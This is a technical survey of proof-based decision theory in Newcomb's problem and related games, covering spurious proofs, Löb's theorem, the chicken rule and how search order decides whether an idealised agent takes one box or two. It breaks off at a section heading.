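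Neither action pays $1,001,000, but that alone doesn't explain why the first two answers are "no", because a theory that refuted an action would prove that the action leads to every outcome, including $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein use this shorter explanation when they run their procedure on a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where the outcomes are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. The procedure finds no proof of 3 for either action, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. A footnote warns that the explanation would fail if PA could prove that the agent defects.

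The same procedure leads the agent to refuse blackmail in a case that Soares and Fallenstein describe in the longer version of their paper. A blackmailer who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is out. The best-outcome-first agent starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It refuses because it finds a proof that refusing leads to that outcome and no proof that paying does, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed.

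### Why spurious proofs cannot mislead it

Each reason in the table covers one query. A more general argument shows that in Newcomb's problem a sound theory contains no spurious proofs about this agent.

1. Suppose that the theory refutes some action a, which means that it proves A()≠a. It then also proves A()=a → U()=1,001,000, because the "if" clause is false.
2. The agent asks about 1,001,000 before any other payoff. It therefore gets a "yes" at this stage, either for a or for the other action.
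3. The agent takes the action in the sentence it found, so the "if" clause of that sentence is true.
4. Since the theory is sound, U() returns 1,001,000. But U() never returns that amount for any agent.
5. So the theory refutes neither action. It cannot prove two payoffs for the same action either, since that would refute the action. The only payoffs it proves are the genuine ones.

Spurious proofs always exist for a halting agent whose whole run PA can trace, but this doesn't apply to the best-outcome-first agent, because it consults an oracle. When the oracle answers that a sentence has no proof, there is no finite calculation for PA to follow. To prove A()=1, PA would have to prove that the first two queries fail. This would prove PA's own consistency, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence and the queries would succeed.

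The Löbian argument for two-boxing fails for a related reason. Let P again be the sentence that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $0. If P were provable, the theory would refute one-boxing, because it also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The first query in the table would then succeed, and the agent would take one box, which makes P false. The theory can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □P → ¬P. Löb's theorem requires □P → P, which the two-box-seeking agent's design provided, so it does not apply here.

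The argument above relied on the highest payoff on the list being out of reach. If some action does achieve it, the theory may prove that the agent does not take the others. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes a simple world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for anything else. The agent first asks whether the good action yields 10. PA proves that it does, and can also prove that the query succeeds, so it proves that the agent takes the good action. PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the bad action, and so proves vacuously that the bad action yields 10 too. But the agent has already acted on a genuine proof about the good action. Had it asked about the bad action first, a proof that this action yields 10 would have led the agent to take it and receive 5, so a sound theory would contain no such proof. Deleting 1,001,000 from the list in Newcomb's problem has the same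 effect. Whatever order the actions come in, any sentence that the agent acts on at the top of the list is true, and no action could do better.

Soares and Fallenstein credit this protection to Benson-Tilsen (2014), *UDT with Known Search Order*, which proves it for a slightly different agent. That agent considers one action at a time, stores the first payoff it can prove for that action, and then picks the action with the highest stored payoff. It is safe if, for every action, it first tries to prove the highest possible payoff. It would store that payoff for a refuted action, and would then have to choose an action with that payoff, though not necessarily the refuted one. If there is no highest payoff, the agent can start with a symbol ∞ that ranks above every number. No world yields ∞, so a sound theory can never prove that the chosen action does. An agent can therefore use the method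 even without a finite list of outcomes to work down.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the guarantee follows from the consistency of PA. Benson-Tilsen, like the argument above, relies on soundness, which is a stronger assumption. The guarantee also requires a proof of what the best action yields. The text of U() supplies one in Newcomb's problem, but there may be no such proof in a world that involves chance or one in which a predictor itself searches for proofs about the agent.

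Soares and Fallenstein are uneasy about the agent's choices even where every payoff is provable. In a game they take from Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise both receive nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting it to adapt. The agent proves that writing 1 yields $1 and that any higher number yields nothing, so it writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a failure to find the best policy. But 1 is the best reply to a human who has written 9, and the guarantee covers only what a given world program pays. The objection doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because no agent can get more than a million from U().

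### Why the guarantee covers only the agent itself

The procedure takes a description of the agent as an input, so it can also evaluate programs other than itself. The forum post *A different angle on UDT* presents it as a function that takes any world and any agent and returns the best action available to that agent. The best-outcome-first agent is the special case in which the procedure evaluates itself.

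In other cases the procedure can give bad advice. For example, if the program always returns Low, PA refutes both High and Med, so the first query about either gets a "yes". If the procedure considers Med first, it recommends Med, which is worth 2, even though High is worth 3.

PA is sound here and the search starts from the best outcome, so both conditions in the guarantee hold. But step 3 of the argument, where the agent acts on the sentence the search found, is missing. The Low program returns Low whatever the recommendation is, so the "if" clause about Med stays false and PA has proved nothing untrue. A best-outcome-first agent that received the same "yes" about itself would take Med and get 2, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

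The program under evaluation need not be as trivial as this one. *A different angle on UDT* adds that an evaluator based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would give bad advice about a best-outcome-first agent based on PA. In Newcomb's problem, for example, ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can carry out the argument of the previous section and prove that the PA-based agent takes one box. The evaluator first checks whether one-boxing yields $1,001,000. The answer is no, since ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000. It then checks whether two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The answer is yes, because ZFC refutes two-boxing and so proves any claim about what would follow from it. The evaluator therefore recommends two-boxing.

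Every axiom in this example is true if those of ZFC are. The evaluator errs because its theory, ZFC, is stronger than the agent's, PA. The agent evaluates itself correctly partly because PA cannot prove what the agent will do, as *A different angle on UDT* also observes. (PA can prove this in the world that pays 10 and 5, but there the agent has already found the best action.) Someone who used the ZFC evaluator to check the agent's work would wrongly conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

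Slepnev recognised the restriction from the start. He wrote in 2010 that his result explained only an agent's "could" about itself, and that if one agent reasoned about another in the same way it would "fail miserably". The post *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the two cases first-person and third-person counterfactuals. It also points out that calling the agent's choice optimal is a third-person claim, because it means that no other agent in the same position would have done better. In Newcomb's problem we can show this without any spurious reasoning, because the genuine implications hold for every agent.

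A simpler evaluator would replace each call to the agent with a fixed action, run the world, and compare the results. It would correctly recommend High to the Low program. A commenter suggested this method to Slepnev, who conceded that proofs add little when the calls are easy to find. Proofs help when the world contains a program equivalent to the agent but written differently, which substitution may miss. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran such a program, replacing only the agent's own call would leave the contents of the opaque box fixed. Two-boxing would then seem to pay $1,000 more, so the evaluator would recommend it.

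An agent facing Newcomb's problem has to evaluate only itself, so the Low program doesn't affect its choice. The program counts against the larger aim of Soares and Fallenstein, which is a procedure that identifies the best action for any agent in any world. They are unsure how far that aim makes sense, and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. In *A different angle on UDT*, the author wants a theory that would recommend High to the Low program, but doubts that one is possible, or even meaningful, without a better account of what an agent is.

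## The case for an agent that defies any proof about its own choice

The order of its queries protects the best-outcome-first agent, because if the theory proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would falsify one of the theory's theorems. The chicken rule, also known as playing chicken with the universe, makes this defence explicit. Under this rule, if the theory proves that the agent does not take an action, the agent takes it immediately.

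The rule appears in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself (UDT is updateless decision theory). In a comment, Nesov dates the rule to April of that year, when his wording was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Shortly before the post he noticed that it gives a much neater result if the agent has an oracle. With T as the agent's theory, the agent is:

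```
for each action a:
    if T proves "A()≠a", return a
for each action a:
    find a payoff u such that T proves "A()=a → U()=u"
    if there is none, stop without choosing
return the action with the highest payoff found
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. The second loop may try payoffs in any order and keeps the first one it finds for each action. If it finds none, Slepnev has the agent "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He calls a problem fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's action, not on the algorithm that produced it. He hoped these are roughly the problems in which the agent completes its search, but said he had no strong argument for this. Newcomb's problem is fair because U() uses nothing about the agent except what A() returns.

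Slepnev wanted to remove the length limit, which he called a "magic constant", from his 2010 agent. Without the chicken rule, an unlimited search might stop at a self-fulfilling spurious proof.

### The two lemmas

Lemma 1 is that T proves the two genuine implications. It requires only that T contain enough arithmetic to derive them from the text of U(), not that T be sound.

Lemma 2 is that if T is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

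1. Suppose that T proves another payoff for some action, for example A()=1 → U()=42.
2. By Lemma 1, T also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. U() cannot equal both, so T proves A()≠1.
3. The first loop therefore finds a refuted action and returns it. This is action 1, unless the agent checks action 2 first and T refutes that too.
4. In either case T has proved that the agent does not do something that it does. T is therefore unsound, contrary to the assumption.

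Steps 3 and 4 also show that the first loop never returns anything if T is sound. The agent moves on to the second loop, finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

The Löbian argument for two-boxing does not work against this agent. A proof that one-boxing yields $0 would imply that the agent will not take one box, and the agent responds to such a proof by taking one box.

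In the first version of his post, Slepnev wrote that step 4 would make T inconsistent, and a reader called Misha pointed out that it only makes T unsound. Whether T is also inconsistent depends on the order in which the agent checks the actions. If T refutes the action that the agent checks first, T also proves that this refutation exists and, from the agent's code, that the agent takes the action, so T is inconsistent. If T refutes only the action that the agent checks second, T would have to prove that the first check fails in order to prove that the agent takes the second action, and that would mean proving its own consistency.

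Commenters worked out that an agent with two actions will not trigger the rule if T remains consistent when "T is consistent" is added to its axioms. Every sound theory meets this condition, but some consistent theories with false axioms do not, and they can trigger the rule.

### Why the theory must be unable to settle the choice

A proof of A()=1 in T causes a problem even though the sentence is true. The agent needs to compare the action it takes with the one it rejects, and if T proves which action it takes, T also proves every claim about the payoff of the rejected one.

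The chicken rule prevents this. A proof of A()=1 would rule out two-boxing, and the rule would then make the agent two-box. Likewise, a proof of A()=2 would make it one-box. A sound theory therefore contains neither proof, so T leaves the agent's action undecided. Slepnev writes that the oracle "ensures that determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". The agent still returns a single fixed value, but there is no finite run that could be traced in T to prove what it is.

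T therefore remains consistent if we add either A()=1 or A()=2 as an axiom. Each extended theory describes what follows from one action, although the agent takes only one of them. In a comment on the same post, Nesov first said that this seemed to "crack a long-standing problem in counterfactual reasoning", then decided it was less interesting than he had thought. One could get much the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot analyse, but that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world program, which is the difficult part.

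The two lemmas nevertheless prove that the agent takes one box. In an exchange under the post, a reader argued that this undermines the result. Any system that can carry out the proof proves A()=1 and so A()≠2. If the agent used that system as T, the chicken rule would make it take both boxes, and the system would have proved something false. The reader concluded that any system able to carry out the proof is unsound.

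It is a mistake to treat the agent as the same program after its theory changes. Suppose the agent uses PA. Lemma 2 assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove but ZFC can. ZFC therefore proves that this agent takes one box. That proof doesn't trigger the rule, because the agent queries its oracle only about proofs in PA. If we give the agent ZFC instead, it becomes a different program, and ZFC cannot prove which choice it makes. We would need a stronger theory that proves ZFC sound.

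| | What PA proves about the choice | What ZFC proves | What a theory that proves ZFC sound proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that uses PA | Nothing | It takes one box | It takes one box |
| Agent that uses ZFC | Nothing | Nothing | It takes one box |

The reader was right that if the agent's theory T is sound, T cannot prove what the agent does. Slepnev also confirmed that T cannot prove Lemma 2. But a proof outside T is enough to show that the agent one-boxes.

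Another reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a search through the proofs of T would ever succeed, and such a search is an ordinary computation. T needs only the assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which guarantees that the two calls to A() in U() agree.

The same undecidability protects the best-outcome-first agent in Newcomb's problem, though PA can settle that agent's choice in some other worlds. If an agent has the chicken rule, a sound theory can't settle its choice in any world. Benson-Tilsen regards starting the search with the payoff ∞ as a version of the rule, and shows that for his kind of agent, only methods equivalent to the rule always succeed.

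### The rule without an oracle

A real program has no oracle, and once it halts, PA can prove what it did. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that such an agent only has to avoid predicting its choice before making it. He calls the rule a diagonal step, after the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In that proof, a program simulates the supposed universal predictor and does the opposite of what the predictor says it will do.

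Let L be at least as long as each of the two genuine proofs, and let the agent search proofs from shortest to longest. Before it looks at payoffs, it checks all proofs up to slightly more than 2L, and if one shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Suppose the later search found a spurious proof that one-boxing yields $0 before it found the genuine one. The spurious proof would be no longer than L, so combining it with the genuine proof and a few extra lines would give a proof, within the range already checked, that the agent won't one-box. The agent would then have taken one box during the first check, making the theory unsound.

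The disadvantage is that someone has to know L in advance, as with the length limit on the 2010 agent. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that raising the threshold changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs about it and so increase L. Nesov agreed this was possible and said L has to be an upper bound that still holds after the threshold rises. In Newcomb's problem the genuine proofs don't depend on how the agent works, so a suitable L exists.

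### Self-knowledge and self-editing

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Nesov distinguishes predicting an event outright from predicting it on the assumption that the agent takes a certain action. The loss of self-knowledge is narrow because the rule blocks only outright predictions of the choice, and T can still prove what each action would yield. Nesov suggests that this combination may be what it means for an agent to control an event.

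One commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a gentler design that lets the agent know its choice. The agent ignores any action that T refutes and picks the best of the rest. Someone objected that this lets T determine the decision. The agent would be asking "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" when it ought to ask what it should do.

In Newcomb's problem this design can lead to two-boxing. Suppose the agent takes both boxes by default if T refutes both actions. If T proves A()=2, it refutes one-boxing. Then either two-boxing is the only action T has not refuted, or T has refuted both actions and the agent two-boxes by default. T can verify this, so it proves □(A()=2) → A()=2. By Löb's theorem T proves A()=2, and the agent takes both boxes. If the default were one-boxing, the same reasoning would make the agent take one box, so the default determines the choice regardless of the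 payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the chicken rule, and leaves the question open. It matters because Demski (2015) argues in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* that the correct way to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently is the one that an agent without it would edit itself to adopt. His example is an agent offered favourable bets on distant digits of pi. Once a calculation shows that it has lost, it sees only a cost in paying and refuses. A partner who can predict this never offers the bet, so the agent would do better to edit itself to pay.

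Demski doesn't apply his test to the chicken rule, and there are arguments both for and against deleting it. A sound theory never triggers the rule, which suggests that deleting it would do no harm. But T cannot prove that the rule is never triggered, since that would establish T's own consistency, and without the rule spurious proofs might become possible. T also cannot prove that the agent as written takes one box, while it easily proves that a program consisting of "return 1" receives $1,000,000. An agent that judged edits by their proved payoffs might therefore replace its whole procedure with that line. When a reader of Slepnev's post asked what was wrong with such a program, the reply was that Slepnev's agent works in many different worlds, so the replacement would do worse wherever one-boxing isn't the right answer.

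### Probabilities in place of proofs

The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by calculating the expected payoff given that it takes the action. The calculation divides by the probability of taking the action, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't, which is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to immediately take any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for agents that assign probabilities to claims about their own beliefs, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. An agent that knows too much about its own beliefs may also be able to work out the expected payoffs of some actions and deduce that it won't take those actions.

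A reader of Slepnev's post suggested instead giving each copy of the agent a small, independent chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random, so that every action has a positive probability. Slepnev thought this would work in Newcomb's problem if the two calls to A() were always replaced together, but not if they were replaced independently.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose the agent is otherwise certain of what A() returns, and let q be the probability that the predictor's call returns 1. If the replacements are independent, the agent learns nothing about the predictor's call from its own action. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q, as the causal theorist argues. If the calls are replaced together, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. But to assume this, someone must already have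 identified the two calls as copies of the same agent, which the search for proofs was supposed to do.

### Facts that accompany the choice

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a "hack" and argues that it guards against only one kind of contradiction. The post describes an agent in a five-and-ten problem that pictures a number if and only if it is about to take the corresponding bill. Brain scans show that the agent will picture 5, and that if it takes the ten, it will picture 10. If we suppose that it takes the ten, then it pictures both numbers, and we can derive any payoff from this contradiction. The proof relies on what the agent pictures, without first establishing which bill the agent takes.

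This doesn't defeat the rule for an agent with an oracle. If T proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that taking the ten would mean picturing 10, then T also proves that the agent does not take the ten. The rule applies whenever such a proof exists, whether or not anyone has written it down and whatever facts it starts from. The agent would then take the ten, so a sound T cannot prove both facts about what it pictures.

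The objection is stronger if the search has a length limit, because the proofs about the picture might fit within the limit while the refutation of the choice is slightly too long. It also applies to an observer who uses the brain scans to evaluate the agent from outside. The observer's theory may well prove what the agent does, as ZFC does for an agent that uses PA, and the agent's rule doesn't affect that theory.

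### How the rule affects other agents

An agent that nobody can predict may be hard to cooperate with. Nesov notes that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would suffer if all predictability disappeared, because each wants to know how the other would respond to cooperation. He again replies that the rule blocks only outright predictions. T may still prove the sentence the players need, "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates". Two identical agents can prove it because their outputs are equal. Slepnev's proof therefore carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, and they cooperate.

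A tiny difference between the players can spoil this. Suppose agents A and B both use PA and are identical except that A first checks for a refutation of defecting, while B first checks for a refutation of cooperating. The payoffs are as before, from 3 for exploiting the other player down to 0 for being exploited.

1. Consider again the consistent but unsound theory formed by adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA. According to this theory PA proves everything, so each agent's first check succeeds. The theory therefore proves that A defects and B cooperates, which gives A 3 and B 0.
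2. Every theorem of PA is also a theorem of this larger theory. So PA cannot prove that defecting gives A any payoff except 3, or that cooperating gives B any payoff except 0.
3. Defecting always pays B at least 1. B therefore never chooses to cooperate, and since PA is sound the chicken rule never makes it cooperate either.
4. If A found a proof that defecting pays 3, it would defect and PA's soundness would guarantee the 3. But A only gets 3 if B cooperates, so there is no such proof.
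5. A finds no payoff for defecting and stops without choosing.

Each of these agents would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The order of the checks matters because it determines what each agent does if the rule is triggered. A sound theory never triggers the rule, but PA cannot prove that the rule is never triggered.

The same difference can rule out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent A checks one-boxing first, and the predictor fills the opaque box by running B, a version of the agent that checks two-boxing first. In the theory with the false axiom, A takes one box, B takes both, and the opaque box is empty. PA therefore cannot prove that one-boxing gives A anything except $0, but two-boxing provably pays at least $1,000. So A either completes its search and takes both boxes, or finds no payoff for some action and stops without choosing. PA's axioms are all true and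 the chicken rule is in place, but Lemma 1 no longer holds, because it relied on both lines of U() calling the same program.

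## Which search orders end in two-boxing

The best-outcome-first agent and the agent with the chicken rule are both protected by what they search for first. The two-box-seeking agent fails with equally true axioms, but it searches only for proofs that favour two-boxing. Search order alone might still mislead an agent without this bias that would accept a proof of any payoff for either action.

Benson-Tilsen starts from a gap in the Löbian argument, the same gap behind the objection that an unbiased agent might find a contrary proof first. The argument moves from "there is a proof that taking the ten yields 0" to "the agent finds that proof." This step is valid only if the theory proves that no proof of another payoff would come earlier, which it can do if the agent's code fixes the search order.

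### A model with a fixed order

The agent has a finite number of actions and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. The order may differ from one action to another. With T as the theory, which is PA in the paper, the agent is:

```
for each action a:
    for each payoff u on the list for a:
        if T proves "A()=a → U()=u":
            store u for a, and go on to the next action
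return the action with the highest stored payoff
```

If two stored payoffs are equal, the agent takes the higher-numbered action, which is two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The agent has an oracle, so it finds a proof whenever one exists.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that T is sound, that the payoff depends only on the agent's action, and that T proves the true payoff of every action, meaning the amount any agent would receive for taking it. Newcomb's problem meets the last two assumptions because T can derive both genuine implications from the text of U().

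His first result is that the order of the payoff list affects the agent's choice only through the first entry. For each action, the agent stores either the first payoff on the list or the true one. If it stores a false payoff, T proves two different payoffs for that action and therefore proves every payoff for it, including the first on the list. The agent's first query then succeeds and it never makes a second, so the payoff it stores is the first on the list. T can also prove that the agent always stores one of these two payoffs, which the later argument uses.

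### Newcomb's problem as a worked example

Benson-Tilsen does not apply his model to Newcomb's problem, but the calculation is short. Let f₁ be the first payoff the agent tries for one-boxing and f₂ the first it tries for two-boxing. The true payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,000. If ties go to two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes exactly when

f₁ ≤ 1,000 and f₂ ≥ f₁.

If ties go to one-boxing, both inequalities become strict, giving f₁ < 1,000 and f₂ > f₁. Four pairs of starting payoffs show the range of results.

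| f₁ (one-boxing) | f₂ (two-boxing) | Choice if ties go to two-boxing | Choice if ties go to one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | One box | One box |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One box | One box |
| 0 | 1,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| 0 | 0 | Both boxes | One box |

The agent that starts with 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing takes both boxes under either tie rule. This can be proved directly.

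1. T proves the genuine implication A()=2 → U()=1,000. This is the agent's first query about two-boxing, so it stores $1,000 for two-boxing.
2. Suppose that T proves A()≠1. Then T also proves A()=1 → U()=0, because the "if" clause is false.
3. This is the agent's first query about one-boxing, so it stores $0 for one-boxing.
4. The agent takes both boxes, since 1,000 is more than 0. So A()≠1 is true.
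5. T can follow steps 1 to 4 from the code, so it proves □(A()≠1) → A()≠1. By Löb's theorem, T proves A()≠1.
6. The supposition in step 2 therefore holds, and the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

Every axiom is true, and the agent treats the two actions alike except in where it starts its search. If its first query about one-boxing had failed, it would have gone on to accept the genuine proof of $1,000,000. The danger is therefore wider than Nesov's diagnosis of the malicious proof supplier Q suggests. In a comment on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, he attributed the problem to a searcher that ignores genuine proofs and accepts only a spurious one, which he called "motivated skepticism". The agent here goes wrong without ignoring any proofs, merely by checking $0 first.

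In the second row of the table, the agent's first query about each action is the genuine implication, so it stores both true payoffs and takes one box. T can verify that both queries succeed, so it proves A()=1, and from that it proves that two-boxing yields any given amount. These proofs don't affect the agent's choice, because it has already stored $1,000 for two-boxing and makes no further queries about it. So T can prove what the agent will do without misleading it, provided that the agent queries the genuine implications first.

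The last row describes an agent that counts up from the lowest payoff, which is a natural way to write such a search. Suppose that ties go to two-boxing and that T refutes one-boxing. The agent then stores $0 for one-boxing. By the lemma, it stores $0 or $1,000 for two-boxing, and in either case it takes both boxes. The rest of the Löbian argument is the same as before.

If ties go to one-boxing, the same argument works in the other direction. If the agent refuted two-boxing, it would store a payoff of $0 for that action and take one box, whether the stored payoff for one-boxing was $0 or $1,000,000. T therefore proves A()≠2, and the agent takes one box. It receives the million, but it stores a spurious $0 for two-boxing. Because the tie rule determines its choice, it would still take one box if the payoffs of the two actions were exchanged.

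The general rule for ties that go to two-boxing follows from three cases:

- **f₁ is more than 1,000.** The agent stores f₁ or 1,000,000 for one-boxing, and both are more than 1,000. If it took both boxes, soundness would require its stored payoff for two-boxing to be exactly 1,000, which is too low to win. So it takes one box.
- **f₁ is at most 1,000, and f₂ is at least f₁.** If T refuted one-boxing, the agent would store f₁ for it and either f₂ or 1,000 for two-boxing. Both are at least f₁, so the agent would take both boxes. By Löb's theorem, it does.
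- **f₁ is at most 1,000, and f₂ is less than f₁.** If T refuted two-boxing, the agent would store f₂ for it and something higher for one-boxing, so it would take one box. By Löb's theorem, it does.

The agent starts at payoff f₁ when it evaluates one-boxing. If f₁ is 1,000 or less, the agent takes the action with the higher starting payoff, and the million in the opaque box doesn't affect its choice. If f₁ is above 1,000, the choice doesn't depend on f₂.

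### The unique safe action

Benson-Tilsen proves a theorem of this kind for any finite number of actions. In his terms, one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff both beat the other's first-tried payoff, with the tie rule settling equal amounts. An action is "safe" if it dominates every action that has a better true payoff, and no action with a worse true payoff dominates it. The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

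In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the worse true payoff, so it is safe if it dominates one-boxing. That requires 1,000 and f₂ both to exceed f₁, which is the rule above. The word "safe" is slightly misleading, because it means that the Löbian argument cannot remove the action, whether or not the action is good for the agent.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the agent takes some unsafe action k. Because T is sound, the agent must have stored the true payoff for k. An action can be unsafe in two ways, and in both cases T can show that a refutation of k would reduce k's stored payoff to its first-tried payoff, so that another action would rank above it and the agent would not take k. So T proves □(A()≠k) → A()≠k, and by Löb's theorem it proves A()≠k. But the agent does take k, which contradicts T's soundness.

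The theorem also lets someone who knows the true payoffs and the first query for each action predict the agent's choice quickly, without an oracle. One action defeats another if it dominates the other, or if it has the better true payoff and the other doesn't dominate it. Benson-Tilsen shows that this relation is transitive, so going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison ends with the action the agent takes.

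### Orders that work in every world

An agent built only for Newcomb's problem is safe with any f₁ above 1,000. But to choose f₁ on that basis, its designer has to know what two-boxing pays, and a search order that works in one world can fail in another.

Suppose the opaque box contains the million whatever the agent does. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so the agent should take both boxes. Suppose also that it uses the order from the second row of the table, which starts with 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing and led it to the right answer in Newcomb's problem. It stores $1,000,000 for one-boxing, since that is its first query and the true payoff. If T refuted two-boxing, the agent would store $1,000 for two-boxing and take one box. By Löb's theorem, T does refute two-boxing, so the agent takes one box and gives up $1,000.

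Benson-Tilsen concludes from the theorem that if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only orders that guarantee the best available payoff are those that start every action at or above the highest possible payoff. If action A has the lowest starting payoff and some possible payoff y is higher than that, then in a world where another action really pays y, that action dominates A. The agent will then never take A, even if A pays far more than y.

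This argument works only if there is a payoff above y, which a finite list may not have. There is therefore a small exception: if an action wins every tie, the agent can safely start at the second-highest payoff for that action. For example, with the four payoffs 0, 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, and ties going to one-boxing, the agent can start at 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing then dominates one-boxing only if it pays 1,001,000, and in that case no action could do better. The exception doesn't affect unbounded payoffs or the practical advice to start at the top.

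Starting every list with the symbol ∞, which is not a payoff in any world, has the same effect as the chicken rule. In both designs, if T proved that the agent would not take some action, T would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and the agent compares only the genuine payoffs.

The section title "Playing chicken is the only way to win" is broader than the paper's result. The abstract, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), limits the claim to "this class of simple agents", which know their own search order, have an oracle and stop at the first payoff they can prove for each action. The paper describes the result as "some small evidence" that an agent with unlimited powers of deduction may have to restrict its self-knowledge, and gives this as a reason to study agents that do not know every consequence of their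 beliefs.

### Searching the shortest proofs first

A program without an oracle has to go through proofs one at a time, usually from shortest to longest. This order looks promising for Newcomb's problem because the genuine proofs need only a few substitutions in the text of U(), whereas a spurious proof has to involve the agent's code and usually an argument about provability. An agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each action would then find the genuine payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant expect the same in the plain five-and-ten problem.

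A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed calling an implication P → Q "silly" if the most efficient way to prove it is to prove ¬P or to prove Q. Slepnev replied that others had already suggested this, and that he could defeat it by changing the formal theory to make some proofs longer than others. A proof that an agent one-boxes would therefore have to depend on the exact order in which the theory's proofs appear, and he knew of no way to reason formally about that.

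His reply gives no example, but a simple one exists. Take an agent that searches the shortest proofs first, keeps the first payoff it finds for each action and takes the action with the higher one. Let its theory be PA with two extra axioms:

- A()=1 → U()=0
- A()=2 → U()=1,000

Each axiom is its own one-line proof, so the agent finds both before it can derive anything else about its payoffs, and it takes both boxes. The first axiom is true because its "if" clause is false, and the second is true because the agent receives $1,000. PA can also prove both without the extra axioms, by tracing the agent's short run to its end. The enlarged theory therefore has exactly the same theorems as PA, and all its axioms are true. The added axioms change only the lengths of proofs, but this is enough to make the agent take both boxes and receive $999,000 less than it would have by taking one.

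Which proof is shortest therefore depends on the axioms chosen to express the theory, as well as on what the theory proves. A designer who uses the standard axioms of PA avoids this particular problem, but still has to show that no spurious proof comes first for some other reason.

### An agent that guards the first proof it finds

In 2012 Slepnev proposed an agent that combines the shortest-first search with the chicken rule. It works in three steps:

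1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Search all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for a refutation of some action. If one turns up, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Nesov's earlier version without an oracle also checked for refutations up to a certain length, but someone had to set that length in advance. Slepnev's agent works out that length from the proofs it finds, so it has no fixed limit on proof length.

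This version avoids spurious proofs for the same reason as Nesov's, provided that 10ᴸ is large enough for step 2 to reach the refutation that follows from a spurious proof and a genuine one together. L is probably larger than the length of U()'s code, because a proof has to state its conclusion, which is about U(). In Newcomb's problem, a limit of 10ᴸ characters is then easily enough for the genuine proofs and the slightly longer refutation.

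The check also prevents the two extra axioms above from leading to two-boxing. With those axioms, this agent would derive A()≠1 in step 2 and take one box, which would make the first axiom false. Adding that axiom would therefore make the theory unsound for this agent.

A reader asked why the check has to reach 10ᴸ when L+1 might do. If a spurious proof derives a payoff by first proving A()≠1, it already contains the refutation, which is therefore shorter than L. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice, and said that the larger bound made it easier to prove things about the agent. The larger bound can still matter, because in a Löbian proof A()≠1 may appear only under a temporary assumption, so the proof need not contain an outright refutation. The agent can then get one only by combining the spurious proof with the genuine proof, and the resulting refutation may be longer than L+1.

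Nesov gave another reason for the wide margin. If two sentences assign different payoffs to the same action and their shortest proofs differ by ten characters, that difference is too small to make either sentence more natural. Step 2 forces a larger difference. The agent would act on any refutation shorter than 10ᴸ, so a sound theory cannot contain a rival proof nearly as short as the one the agent already has. Nesov wrote that the agent takes the first argument it finds and will "actively defend it against any close competition".

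The guarantee no longer holds if the genuine proof is more than exponentially longer than a spurious one, because the refutation then lies beyond 10ᴸ. Replacing 10ᴸ with a faster-growing function raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The proof that the agent succeeds also depends on how the world program is written, and it may fail for another program that always returns the same payoff. Slepnev accepted this because he didn't want two programs to count as the same decision problem just because they have the same output. He suspected that someone could construct a world that defeats the agent, but he hadn't found one.

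### Whether a world can force a spurious proof to come first

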